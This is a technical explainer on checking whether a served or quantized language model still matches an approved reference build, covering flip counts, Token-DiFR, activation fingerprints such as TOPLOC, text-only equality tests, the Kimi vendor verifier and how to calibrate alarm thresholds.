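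| Mildly harmful request newly allowed | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Dangerous request newly allowed | 500 | 3 | 0 |
| All flips listed | | 60 | 182 |
| Weighted total | | 1,665 | 200 |

Build B has three times as many flips but is a much better choice. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the operator should check how much the conclusion depends on them. Here, with the other weights fixed, build B has the lower total as long as allowing a dangerous request counts at least 12 times as much as blocking a harmless one. The report should always include the unweighted counts. It should list improvements, such as a dangerous request that the quantized build newly blocks, on a separate line and not give them negative weight.

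The same counts should appear for each subgroup that matters, such as each language, type of user or kind of request. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 requests are in English and 95 of them flip, while 45 of the 500 requests in Swahili flip. The overall rate is 1.4%, but the rate is 1% for English requests and 9% for Swahili requests. Each rate should appear with its interval and the number of inputs behind it, because rates for small groups are uncertain. With 45 flips in 500, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 12%.

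### Correcting flips instead of accepting them

For some small classifiers, the operator doesn't have to accept any flips. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's system, CoMPAQt, detects answers that quantization might have changed and recomputes them at higher precision.

Before deployment, the system finds, for each class $c$, the largest margin $d_c$ with which the quantized network can predict $c$ on any possible input for which the original network predicts another class. If the quantized network later predicts $c$ with a margin above $d_c$, the original network must also predict $c$. If the margin is $d_c$ or less, the predictions may still match, but the system runs the input through a 12-bit version, then if necessary a 16-bit version, and finally the 32-bit original. The final prediction always matches the original network's.

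Finding $d_c$ is a hard optimization problem because rounding turns each neuron's output into a step function, with up to 256 steps in an 8-bit network. The system replaces most of these steps with a band that contains them, which makes the problem manageable but gives a higher bound than necessary. As a result, the system sends many answers for recomputation that already matched the reference. The table shows this for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

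| Precision | Test images on which the networks agreed | Test images with guaranteed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98.66% | 13.95% |
| 12-bit | 99.91% | 90.98% |
| 16-bit | 99.99% | 99.42% |

At 8 bits, the system had to recompute about 86% of the images to catch flips on little more than 1%. For this network, starting at 12 bits took less computation than starting at 8. Across all the networks in the main comparison, the system that started at 8 bits needed about a quarter as much computation for multiplication as the original network. That was about twice as much as plain 8-bit quantization, which comes with no guarantee. In the aircraft simulations, a version of the system followed the 32-bit networks' path exactly in all 10,000 encounters, using less than a sixth as much computation for multiplication.

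Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also offer a version for devices that can't store the higher-precision networks. It trains several similar networks, quantizes them all, and returns the first answer that meets its bound. This is less suitable for a certified model, because an answer guaranteed to match one of the other networks may still differ from the certified model's.

The networks in these tests had only two hidden layers or two convolutional layers, and the search for a bound often reached its 90-minute limit. The difficulty grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method is far from usable on a language model. The guarantee also covers only the rounding prescribed by the quantization scheme. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave errors and nondeterminism introduced by the hardware to future work, so an operator who uses the method still has to compare the approved build with the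 one in production.

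## Comparing generated text with the reference

Comparing finished texts is a poor way to find out whether a served language model has changed. With random sampling, even two correct runs usually produce different text. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but one different token still changes the context for all the later ones. The number of differing tokens therefore mostly reflects how early the first difference occurs. In a 500-token answer, a disagreement at token 10 can change the next 490 tokens, while the same disagreement at token 400 can change only the last 100.

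### Scoring the recorded answer

Teacher forcing avoids this problem. The reference model processes the recorded prompt and answer together and computes next-token logits at every position, so a 500-token answer yields 500 comparisons, each using the same preceding tokens that the production model had at that position.

Scoring an answer also takes less computing than generating one. A model generating text must finish each token before it starts the next, and it reads its weights from memory every time. When the whole answer already exists, the model can process all positions in parallel in a single pass. Estimates of the saving vary widely. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a single pass often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained on computers whose owners the organizers did not have to trust,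 reports that checking their work is up to 100 times faster than the original generation. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims that a check takes about 1% of the original computation, but its formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of prompt and answer. The result is 1% only when the prompt makes up a hundredth of the text, and it rises to 50% when the prompt is as long as the answer. An operator planning a budget should use the smallest of these estimated savings.

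### Token-DiFR

If production used greedy decoding, the engineer can count the positions where the recorded token isn't the reference's top choice. This count is useless with random sampling, because a correct model often picks a token other than its top choice. Karvonen and colleagues published Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference) in November 2025. It handles random sampling by repeating the random part of the choice as well.

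A program draws its random numbers from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Many serving programs, including vLLM, use them in a procedure called Gumbel-max sampling. For every token $i$ in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number $g_i$ from a bell-like distribution with a long right tail, called the Gumbel distribution. It multiplies this noise by the temperature $T$, adds the result to the logit $\ell_i$, and picks the token with the highest total:

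$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i, \qquad \hat{t} = \arg\max_i z_i$$

Adding Gumbel noise to each logit and picking the token with the highest sum samples each token with exactly its probability. At temperature zero, there is no noise and decoding is greedy. If the reference uses the production seed, it adds the same noise to each logit as the deployed model did. If the sampling settings also match, the two models can pick different tokens only if their logits differ.

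The engineer next measures how far the recorded token $t^*$ fell short of the reference's own choice $\hat{t}$:

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same. The table shows an example for one position, using invented numbers and a temperature of 1.

| Token | Reference's logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 3.10 | 0.20 | 3.30 |
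| lake | 2.90 | 0.45 | 3.35 |
| sea | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |

The reference picks "lake", although "river" has the higher logit. If production also wrote "lake", the gap is 0. If production wrote "river", the gap is 0.05, and rounding could explain it. The order would change if production's logit for "river" were just 0.03 higher than the reference's and its logit for "lake" 0.03 lower. If production wrote "sea", the gap is 0.95, which would take a much larger change in the logits.

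Many services exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k filtering keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest logits, and top-p filtering keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$. If the production model generated a token that the reference excludes, the gap is infinite. The engineer therefore sets a maximum and counts every larger gap as that maximum. Without this clipping, one gap of 9 in a correct run would add as much to the total as 180 gaps of 0.05.

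Finally, the engineer averages the clipped gaps over many tokens, because most tokens match even when production has a fault. The engineer sets the clipping maximum at a high percentile of the gaps from runs known to be correct. The 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting quantization, while the 99.999th was better for rare bugs. In some tests, a well-chosen maximum reduced the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

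### What the method detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in nine configurations, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They report about a million tokens per configuration, though their score tables list between 380,000 and 810,000. The reference ran in bfloat16 on one H200 GPU under vLLM. Four other configurations were also correct but used A100 GPUs, split the model across four GPUs, or ran it with Hugging Face's software. The remaining four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an attention cache stored in 8-bit floating point, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. The table shows how many of production's tokens matched the reference's choice in seven of the nine configurations.

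| Production configuration | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, same GPU and software | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Correct, A100 GPU | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Correct, Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 8-bit attention cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

For the two smaller models, every correct configuration matched more often than any faulty one. Karvonen and colleagues give a general figure of over 98% for correct runs, but it doesn't hold for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where a correct run with the Hugging Face software matched less often than one with an 8-bit cache. They therefore left the Hugging Face runs out of the main set of acceptable configurations for that model. They say it is up to the user whether to accept differences of this size.

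The AUC measures detection on sampled batches of tokens. It is the chance that a faulty batch scores higher than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the scores separate the two kinds of batch perfectly. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. It uses a stricter version of the AUC that includes only thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

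| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Temperature of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's main claim is that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. That is true of the ordinary AUC, but an operator who can tolerate few false alarms should plan for closer to 1,000 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit attention cache typically took between 1,000 and 5,000. Even 10,000 tokens are cheap to score, since models generate text for a few dollars per million tokens. But a batch of that size usually contains many answers, and the result applies to the batch as a whole, so it can't rule out a problem with any single answer.

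The table of matching tokens helps explain why the check missed the temperature change. That change altered only about 1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens, while the move to an A100, which the check had to accept, altered 3%. When both sides used the same H200 setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change.

Averaging can also hide a fault that affects few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, on 1% of tokens, picked between the two leading candidates with equal probability, regardless of their logits. They could not detect it from the average gap on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then set every gap below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging, so that only the largest gaps counted, and detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An engineer who already has the gaps can calculate both averages with almost no extra computation.

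Token-DiFR needs the seed of each request and a copy of the sampling procedure, so an operator has to log the seeds and keep the procedure fixed. The method can work with other sampling procedures, but the formula for the gap changes. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them, makes the method more complicated. The server would have to record whether each token was accepted or replaced. Karvonen and colleagues outlined such a check but did not test it.

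### Reading in one pass and writing token by token

Teacher forcing itself introduces a numerical difference, because the deployed model generated the answer one token at a time and the reference processes it in one pass. In the kernel study of August 2026, Chen found that this alone changed the top choice at 8.6% of positions.

The correct runs in the Token-DiFR experiments contain the same difference, yet Karvonen and colleagues found that only about 1% of tokens changed in the two smaller models when the setup matched. They used bfloat16, data-centre GPUs and random sampling, whereas Chen used a model with 8-bit weights and activations, a consumer GPU and greedy decoding. Neither study shows which of these choices explains the gap between their results, so an operator can't assume that either figure applies to their own deployment.

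To set the baseline, the approved build should therefore also generate its answers token by token, under a realistic load, and the reference should then process them in one pass. Suppose the engineer instead runs the reference twice on the same 10,000 tokens and finds no flips. If production's answers later show 880 flips, production will appear to have a serious fault. But if the approved build's answers show 860, production has only 20 more, which could easily be chance.

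The baseline answers should also be as long as those in production. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compared a model's internal values during generation with those from a single pass, using answers of about 2,000 tokens. The differences grew moderately towards the end of the answers, because later tokens depend on stored results that already contain small errors.

One-pass scoring also can't predict where the outputs of two versions would first differ if each generated its own text. When Chen tested this with the two kernels, the first flip under teacher forcing was not where their generated texts first differed. Flip rates are still useful, but the position of a single flip means little.

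### Checking without a shared seed

Many services don't let the user set a seed, or don't record the one they used. A customer can avoid the problem by requesting answers at temperature zero, since greedy decoding adds no noise. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts, scored about half a million tokens per company against their own bfloat16 copy of the model, and compared the results with those of their quantized copies.

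Groq scored between the bfloat16 copy and the copy with an 8-bit cache, which fits the near-bfloat16 service it advertised. Silicon Flow scored close to an 8-bit floating-point model, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably accounts for much of their difference. A high score shows only that a service differs from the chosen reference, so the engineer still has to find out why. A dishonest company could also pass the greedy test by running the proper model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests.

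An engineer can use *cross-entropy* to check sampled answers without the seed. Each recorded token scores $-\ln p(t^*)$, where $p(t^*)$ is the probability the reference gave it. A token scores 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 3.0 if it was 5%. The average score should rise if production's probabilities have moved away from the reference's, because production will then more often generate tokens to which the reference gives a low probability.

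Average cross-entropy changes only slightly between setups, while the scores of individual tokens vary a great deal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.50 for the correct setup, 0.53 with an 8-bit cache and 0.56 with 4-bit weights, while the standard deviation across single tokens was about 0.93. If we treat tokens as independent, the average of 1,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.03, so 4-bit weights shift it by only two standard errors and an 8-bit cache by only one. For faults such as quantization, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that cross-entropy needs roughly five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR.

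Cross-entropy also depends on what users ask for. A correct model gets a higher score when it writes a list of random numbers than when it counts from 1 to 100, because random numbers are harder to predict. If requests change between the baseline and the check, the average can change even when nothing is wrong with the deployed model. Scoring the approved build's own answers to the same prompts removes most of this problem.

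A dishonest operator can defeat the cross-entropy measure by lowering the temperature, which can cancel the rise in average cross-entropy caused by quantization. When Karvonen and colleagues served Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.89 instead of 1.0, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance. The lower temperature slightly increased the average Token-DiFR gap, because it changed how the noise affected each choice.

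Cross-entropy is still worth calculating when the seed is available. It detected the temperature of 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B that the average gap had missed, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Both measures use the same logits, so calculating cross-entropy as well takes almost no extra computation.

### Comparing internal values

Token-based checks need many tokens because a matching token gives no direct evidence about the logits behind it. An operator who can modify the server can also record some of the model's activations, which differ slightly between the deployed model and the reference even when the chosen tokens are the same. Recording all of them would take too much space, since the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token.

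Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random projection. Production and the reference use a shared seed to create the same random matrix $P$, which turns the activation vector $a$ into a short fingerprint $f = Pa$ of perhaps eight numbers. The server stores the fingerprint with the answer. The reference later processes the same answer, computes its own fingerprint $\hat{f}$, and measures the distance $\lVert f - \hat{f} \rVert$. Random projections approximately preserve distances, so fingerprints that are far apart indicate activations that are far apart. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and an 8-bit attention cache from 16 to 20 tokens.

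In TOPLOC, the method of Ong and colleagues, the server records only the 128 largest activations in the last layer, once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects the largest values least. Ong and colleagues compared the activations' exponents, which give each number's rough size, from generation with those from a single pass. At the 2,048th token, 99.5% of exponents matched among the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096.

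Storing each of the 128 values with its position would take 6 bytes, or 768 bytes in total. TOPLOC instead stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, at 2 bytes each. One more number, needed for decoding, brings the record to 258 bytes. To check the record, the reference calculates its own 128 largest values and compares them with the polynomial's values at those positions. In bfloat16, the check fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the values with matching exponents differ by more than 10 units on average or 8 at the median.

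Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC missed no changes and raised no false alarms in their tests, which covered different models, prompts and number formats. Karvonen and colleagues object that one set of limits for all models is too loose to detect small changes such as quantization. The limits seem to be more of a problem than the recorded values, because TOPLOC detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens once Karvonen and colleagues had fitted the threshold to each model. Their own method still needed less storage. With the model on an A100 and the reference on an H200, it detected an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 using 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

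Neither method can verify how production chose its tokens. A dishonest operator could have a cheaper model write the answer, or insert an advertisement into it, and then run the approved model over the finished text to produce fingerprints that match, because the approved model did process that text. With Activation-DiFR, a wrong seed or temperature was practically undetectable at a 1% false alarm rate. *INTELLECT-2* therefore describes separate checks on sampling and on the data, in addition to TOPLOC.

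Karvonen and colleagues argue that cheating of this kind saves the operator nothing, because the approved model still has to run. But they also estimate that a single pass is several times faster than generation, so cheating could still save some computing. This hardly matters for an operator checking its own servers, which can use fingerprints to find faults in the model's computation and Token-DiFR to find faults in the sampling.

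Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a particular computation was performed, but they are still too slow for routine use. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would need about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the model's parts. On a 70-billion-parameter model, a proof took 21 minutes and had a 1.9% chance of covering any one faulty part in the middle of the model. The proof applies to a fixed-point version of the model rather than the floating-point original. For a smaller model, the two versions had the same top choice at only about 85% of positions, so proving that the fixed-point version ran correctly leaves a large difference between them unexamined.

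### When only the text is available

An outside auditor who lacks the seeds and internal values can only send the same prompts to production and to the reference many times and compare the two sets of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, treats this as a statistical test of whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

Their test uses a similarity function $k$, such as the share of positions at which two texts have the same character. It compares the average similarity within each collection with the average similarity between them:

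$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{ref},\text{ref}) + \overline{k}(\text{prod},\text{prod}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{ref},\text{prod})$$

This quantity is called the maximum mean discrepancy. If two reference answers match at 40% of positions on average, two production answers also match at 40%, and a reference answer and a production answer match at 36%, the discrepancy is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.08. If production is correct, a mixed pair should be as similar as any other, so the discrepancy should be close to zero.

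The similarity function determines how many answers the auditor needs. A function that counts only identical texts as similar can detect any difference between the distributions given enough samples, but it may need an enormous number because long answers almost never repeat exactly. Comparing characters gives useful information from far fewer answers, but it misses differences that leave the average similarities unchanged.

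The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, requires only one answer per prompt from production. The auditor draws many answers from the reference, typically 100, and uses the reference's probabilities to find where production's answer ranks among them. If production runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. If production's answers are consistently among the least likely, the model has changed. Karvonen and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the unquantized originals with this test. It is therefore a poor choice for detecting the small differences that matter when production should match an approved 8-bit build.

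Text-only tests are easier when the possible answers are restricted. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test for models that use tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. The test records only which tool the model chooses for each kind of request, so identical answers are common. The discrepancy is then the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of frequencies. If the reference chooses three tools 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the production model chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the discrepancy is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.02. The auditor learns nothing about the rest of the text.

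### The Kimi K2 vendor comparisons

The best-known public comparison of this kind, which also looks at tool use, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. Many other companies sell access to these models. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that the model performed inconsistently across vendors and that customers could not easily check for this. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, Moonshot's program sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the vendor's tool calls with those of Moonshot's own service.

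One measure is whether each tool call has the format that the tool requires. Another, the F1 score, measures whether the vendor calls a tool on the same prompts as the official service. If each calls a tool on 500 prompts but only 400 of those prompts are the same, the F1 score is 80%, even though the totals are equal.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* shows why both measures are necessary. In its results of 15 November 2025, the official service made 1,958 tool calls and the vendor Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer, although every call from both had the correct format. The row for Moonshot's own faster "Turbo" service lists a similarity of at least 73%. The test sampled randomly at a temperature of 1.0, so even a correct service can't be expected to make the same decision every time, and a vendor's score means little without a repeat run of the official service for comparison. Karvonen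 and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% in an earlier round.

A low score doesn't show that a vendor has quantized the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the official results with vLLM. Its main advice is to use copies of the model with updated chat templates.

Moonshot has since expanded the program into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with the Kimi K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the earlier complaints to wrong sampling parameters set by vendors and users. The new program therefore starts by checking that a service enforces settings such as the temperature, and a vendor must pass this check before moving on to the other five. Four of those are benchmarks, covering text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers and programming. Moonshot chose the mathematics test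 partly because long answers expose attention cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The last check is the comparison of tool calls.

A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The test of text in images takes only five minutes, so a vendor could repeat it often. Moonshot has kept the programming test private because it depends on a separate test environment. The company also gives vendors early access to new models so they can find faults before release, and it has promised a public leaderboard. The benchmarks broaden the programme, but their total scores can stay the same when individual answers change. Only the tool-call comparison checks a vendor's decision against the official service's decision for each prompt.

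## Setting the threshold for divergence

A replay produces a number, such as a count of flips or an average Token-DiFR gap, and the operator has to decide how large it can get before someone acts. This takes two limits. The first is for detecting whether production has changed from the approved build, and it comes from baseline variation, the differences that approved configurations show among themselves. The second is for deciding whether the difference is acceptable, and it depends on how much a changed answer harms the people who rely on it. The people responsible for the application have to set this second limit before they see any results, or they will be tempted to put it just above whatever the replay found.

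### A limit for change and a limit for harm

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model's parameters are the same as when monitoring began, and a good detector keeps false alarms, missed changes and the cost of queries low. A replay check needs a broader null hypothesis, that production is running in one of the approved configurations, because a new kernel can change the outputs while the parameters stay the same.

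The limit for harm depends on how many harmful decisions are tolerable. Suppose a safety filter handles a million requests a day, and reviewers have found that about 2% of flips change a decision in a way that matters. If the people responsible can tolerate 60 such decisions a day, they can tolerate 3,000 flips a day, a flip rate of 0.3%.

Suppose also that the approved build flips on 0.1% of inputs when an engineer replays it in another approved configuration. The table shows four possible production results. The alarm for change is set at 19 flips in 10,000 inputs. The upper bound is the highest flip rate that is plausible at 95% confidence.

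| Flips | Inputs | Alarm for change? | Upper bound on flip rate | Shown to be below 0.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10,000 | no | 0.19% | yes |
| 19 | 10,000 | yes | 0.28% | yes |
| 35 | 10,000 | yes | 0.46% | no |
| 1 | 1,000 | no | 0.47% | no |

Nineteen flips probably mean that production has changed, and an engineer should find out why, but they are no reason for the operator to take the filter out of service. The single flip in 1,000 inputs matches the number expected from the baseline, so it is no cause for alarm, but the sample is too small to show that the filter is acceptable.

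*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 language-model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The monitor flagged a change only if the shift exceeded both an absolute limit and a limit based on that service's own past variation. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. The absolute limit removed shifts too small to be interesting, but it wasn't based on the harm a shift could do, so it can't replace a limit that is.

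### What an alarm at 19 flips catches

With 10,000 inputs and a baseline flip rate of 0.1%, the expected number of flips is 10. The actual number varies from check to check even if nothing has changed. If the inputs are independent, it closely follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of at least $k$ flips when the expected number is $\lambda$ is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}$$

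For $\lambda = 10$ and $k = 19$, this gives 0.7%, so an operator who runs the check every day will get two or three false alarms a year. If the true flip rate rises to 0.3%, the expected number of flips is 30 and the alarm fires about 99% of the time. If it rises only to 0.15%, the expected number is 15 and the alarm fires about 18% of the time. The table compares this limit with a lower and a higher one.

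| Alarm at | False alarms per year, daily checks | Catches 0.15% | Catches 0.2% | Catches 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 flips | 18 | 43% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 19 flips | 2.6 | 18% | 62% | 99% |
| 21 flips | 0.6 | 8% | 44% | 96% |

Moving the limit reduces either false alarms or missed faults but increases the other. Reducing both takes more inputs. Detecting a divergence rate of 0.15% nine times out of ten, with the same 0.7% false alarm rate, takes about 70,000 inputs. An operator who already replays 10,000 a day can reach that number by combining a week's results.

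These figures assume a baseline rate of exactly 0.1%, but the engineer has only estimated that rate. If the estimate comes from 10 flips in 10,000 inputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. At a true rate of 0.15%, an alarm set at 19 flips would fire on 18% of checks of a good deployment, or about 66 times a year. Nineteen flips are also much weaker evidence of divergence when the baseline of 10 is measured than when it is known. If production and the baseline have the same flip rate, and 29 flips are split at random between their samples of 10,000 inputs, production will get 19 or more of them about 7% of the time.

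A baseline of 100,000 inputs with 100 flips narrows the plausible range for the flip rate to about 0.08–0.12%. Even then, the false alarm rate could be nearly 4%. The baseline sample should therefore be many times larger than the routine one. The operator has to run it only once per approved change.

The baseline rate also depends on the inputs. If users start asking harder questions, more answers will have small margins, and the approved build's answers will flip more often even when it is compared with itself. An engineer can account for this by also replaying each day's inputs through two approved configurations, which gives a baseline for the same traffic.

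### The calibration procedure

The formula gives the limit for a count of independent flips. Most other scores, such as an average gap or a KL divergence, don't follow a convenient distribution, so the engineer has to find the limit by experiment, in five steps.

1. Run the approved configurations and compute the score on batches of the same size and kind as the routine check will use.
2. Set aside some of the prompts, with all their answers.
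3. Choose a false alarm rate.
4. Set the limit at the matching percentile of the scores that were not set aside, and measure the false alarm rate on those that were.
5. Introduce known faults and measure how often the score exceeds the limit.

Karvonen and colleagues calibrated Token-DiFR in much this way, but they split their data by token, half for fitting and half for testing, so tokens from one answer could land in both halves. A score that happened to suit those answers would look better on the test half than on new answers, so splitting by prompt is safer.

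The team should base the false alarm rate on how many alarms it can investigate properly. If it runs a daily check and can handle one false alarm a year, it needs a rate below 0.3%. If false alarms come every week, the team will soon stop investigating them. Low rates are hard to measure. If none of 200 held-out batches exceeds the limit, the true rate could still be 1.5%, which would mean five or six false alarms a year.

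A limit also has to fit the size of the sample. Wang and colleagues compare hidden values from a language model on two machines and require that the exponents differ in fewer than 5% of the sampled values. In correct runs on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, the exponents differed in 3 of 64 values, 9 of 256 and 30 of 1,024. With a quantized model, they differed in 12, 42 and 170. If the true rate in correct runs is about 3% and the values are independent, a correct run will break the 5% limit about 12% of the time with a sample of 64, but almost never with a sample of 1,024. Wang and colleagues also use a looser limit of 8% for the small samples that go onto a blockchain, which lowers the false alarm rate to about 1% with 64 values.

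The injected faults should resemble ones that could occur in deployment, such as an 8-bit attention cache, an old prompt template, a different kernel or a wrong sampling temperature. For each fault, the engineer records the share of batches that raise an alarm at the fixed limit. A reviewer can then test a specific claim, such as "The check catches an 8-bit cache in 97% of batches of 5,000 tokens." Without such a figure, a long run with no alarms may only mean that the limit is too high.

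The engineer should also run the unmodified build through the fault-injection procedure and check that its alarm rate matches the chosen false alarm rate. A mismatch would suggest that the detector is responding to a difference unrelated to the faults. Karvonen and colleagues trained their detectors on correct runs from several kinds of hardware and faulty runs from only one. Some detectors then picked up the hardware difference and reported a slight difference even between runs that should have been indistinguishable.

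### Which approved configurations to pool

Many services run on more than one kind of chip, so the engineer must choose between one limit for all chips and a separate limit for each. In the Token-DiFR experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, accepting runs on A100 GPUs as well as the H200 hid a small change in temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues also accepted runs with Hugging Face's software, an 8-bit attention cache became hard to detect, though 4-bit weights and wrong seeds were still easy to detect.

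The paper leaves the Hugging Face runs out of its main analysis because those runs differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did. The decision is defensible, but the paper's scores show that it did not apply the rule evenly. The table gives the gap at two percentiles.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B run | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | In the main pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 0.00 | 0.01 | yes |
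| H200, four GPUs | 0.10 | 0.72 | yes |
| A100, four GPUs | 0.10 | 0.75 | yes |
| A100 | 0.61 | 4.02 | yes |
| Hugging Face software | 2.26 | 5.24 | no |
| 8-bit attention cache (fault) | 0.52 | 1.80 | |

The single A100 exceeded the 8-bit cache at both percentiles, and they kept the A100. An operator who faces the same choice should write down the rule before deciding, and base it on evidence that the configuration is fit for use, such as its results on the approval tests. An operator who excludes a configuration must either take it out of service or give it its own limit, because otherwise every check on it will raise an alarm.

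Separate limits can catch faults that a shared limit misses. Suppose chip A normally produces 2 flips in 10,000 inputs and chip B produces 20. To keep the false alarm rate below 0.7% on chip B, a shared limit has to be 33 flips. If a fault then raises chip A's flips from 2 to 20, the shared limit catches it less than 1% of the time. A limit for chip A alone would be 7 flips and would catch the same fault almost every time. Under a shared limit, a fault can add the most flips without being detected on the configuration that normally produces the fewest, so the engineer should inject each fault there as well.

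Separate limits can also reveal a server that diverges less than expected. Karvonen and colleagues treat only larger differences as suspicious because they want to catch providers that cut corners. An operator who wants to know whether anything has changed should also check for unusually small differences. If a server listed as chip B suddenly produces only 2 flips, the records may be wrong.

Setting a separate limit for each configuration requires the operator to know which configuration answered each request. An outside auditor usually doesn't know, and a provider who could choose which configuration to report afterwards would choose the one with the loosest limit. Each configuration also needs its own baseline. Five chips, three layouts and two software versions make 30 configurations, so baselines of 100,000 inputs each require three million replays. An operator with reliable logs and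 a few configurations should use separate limits. A shared limit suits an outside auditor, or a service that moves requests between machines without recording where they ran.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a way to set a tolerance without testing every configuration. The engineer keeps one reference setup, introduces a small known disturbance such as an 8-bit cache, and treats any difference up to the size of the one it causes as harmless. The check will then ignore an undeclared 8-bit cache by design, so this method makes sense only if the operator would accept that change.

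### Worst-case bounds and measured limits in TAO

A check can also set limits on the numbers inside the model for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes such limits for a market in which strangers run a model for a customer and anyone may challenge a result by repeating the computation. It uses two kinds of limit for each operation.

The first is a worst-case bound, which they derive from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. For a sum of $n$ numbers, the rounding error is at most

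$$\gamma_{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku}$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the bound is about 0.024. It assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and that all of them point the same way. If they point in random directions, most cancel, and a bound that grows with the square root of $n$ holds with at least 99.93% probability. In the same example this bound is about 0.0015. Yao and colleagues don't carry either bound from one operation to the next, because after many layers it would be too wide to be of any use.

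The other kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of Nvidia GPU, and compared the outputs of every operation between each pair of GPUs. For each comparison they computed 22 percentiles of the absolute difference and 22 of the relative difference. They took the largest value at each percentile across all inputs and GPU pairs, and multiplied it by a safety factor of 3 to set the limit. For example, if the largest 95th percentile was 0.000002, the limit is 0.000006, so a result fails if more than 5% of the operation's outputs differ by more than that.

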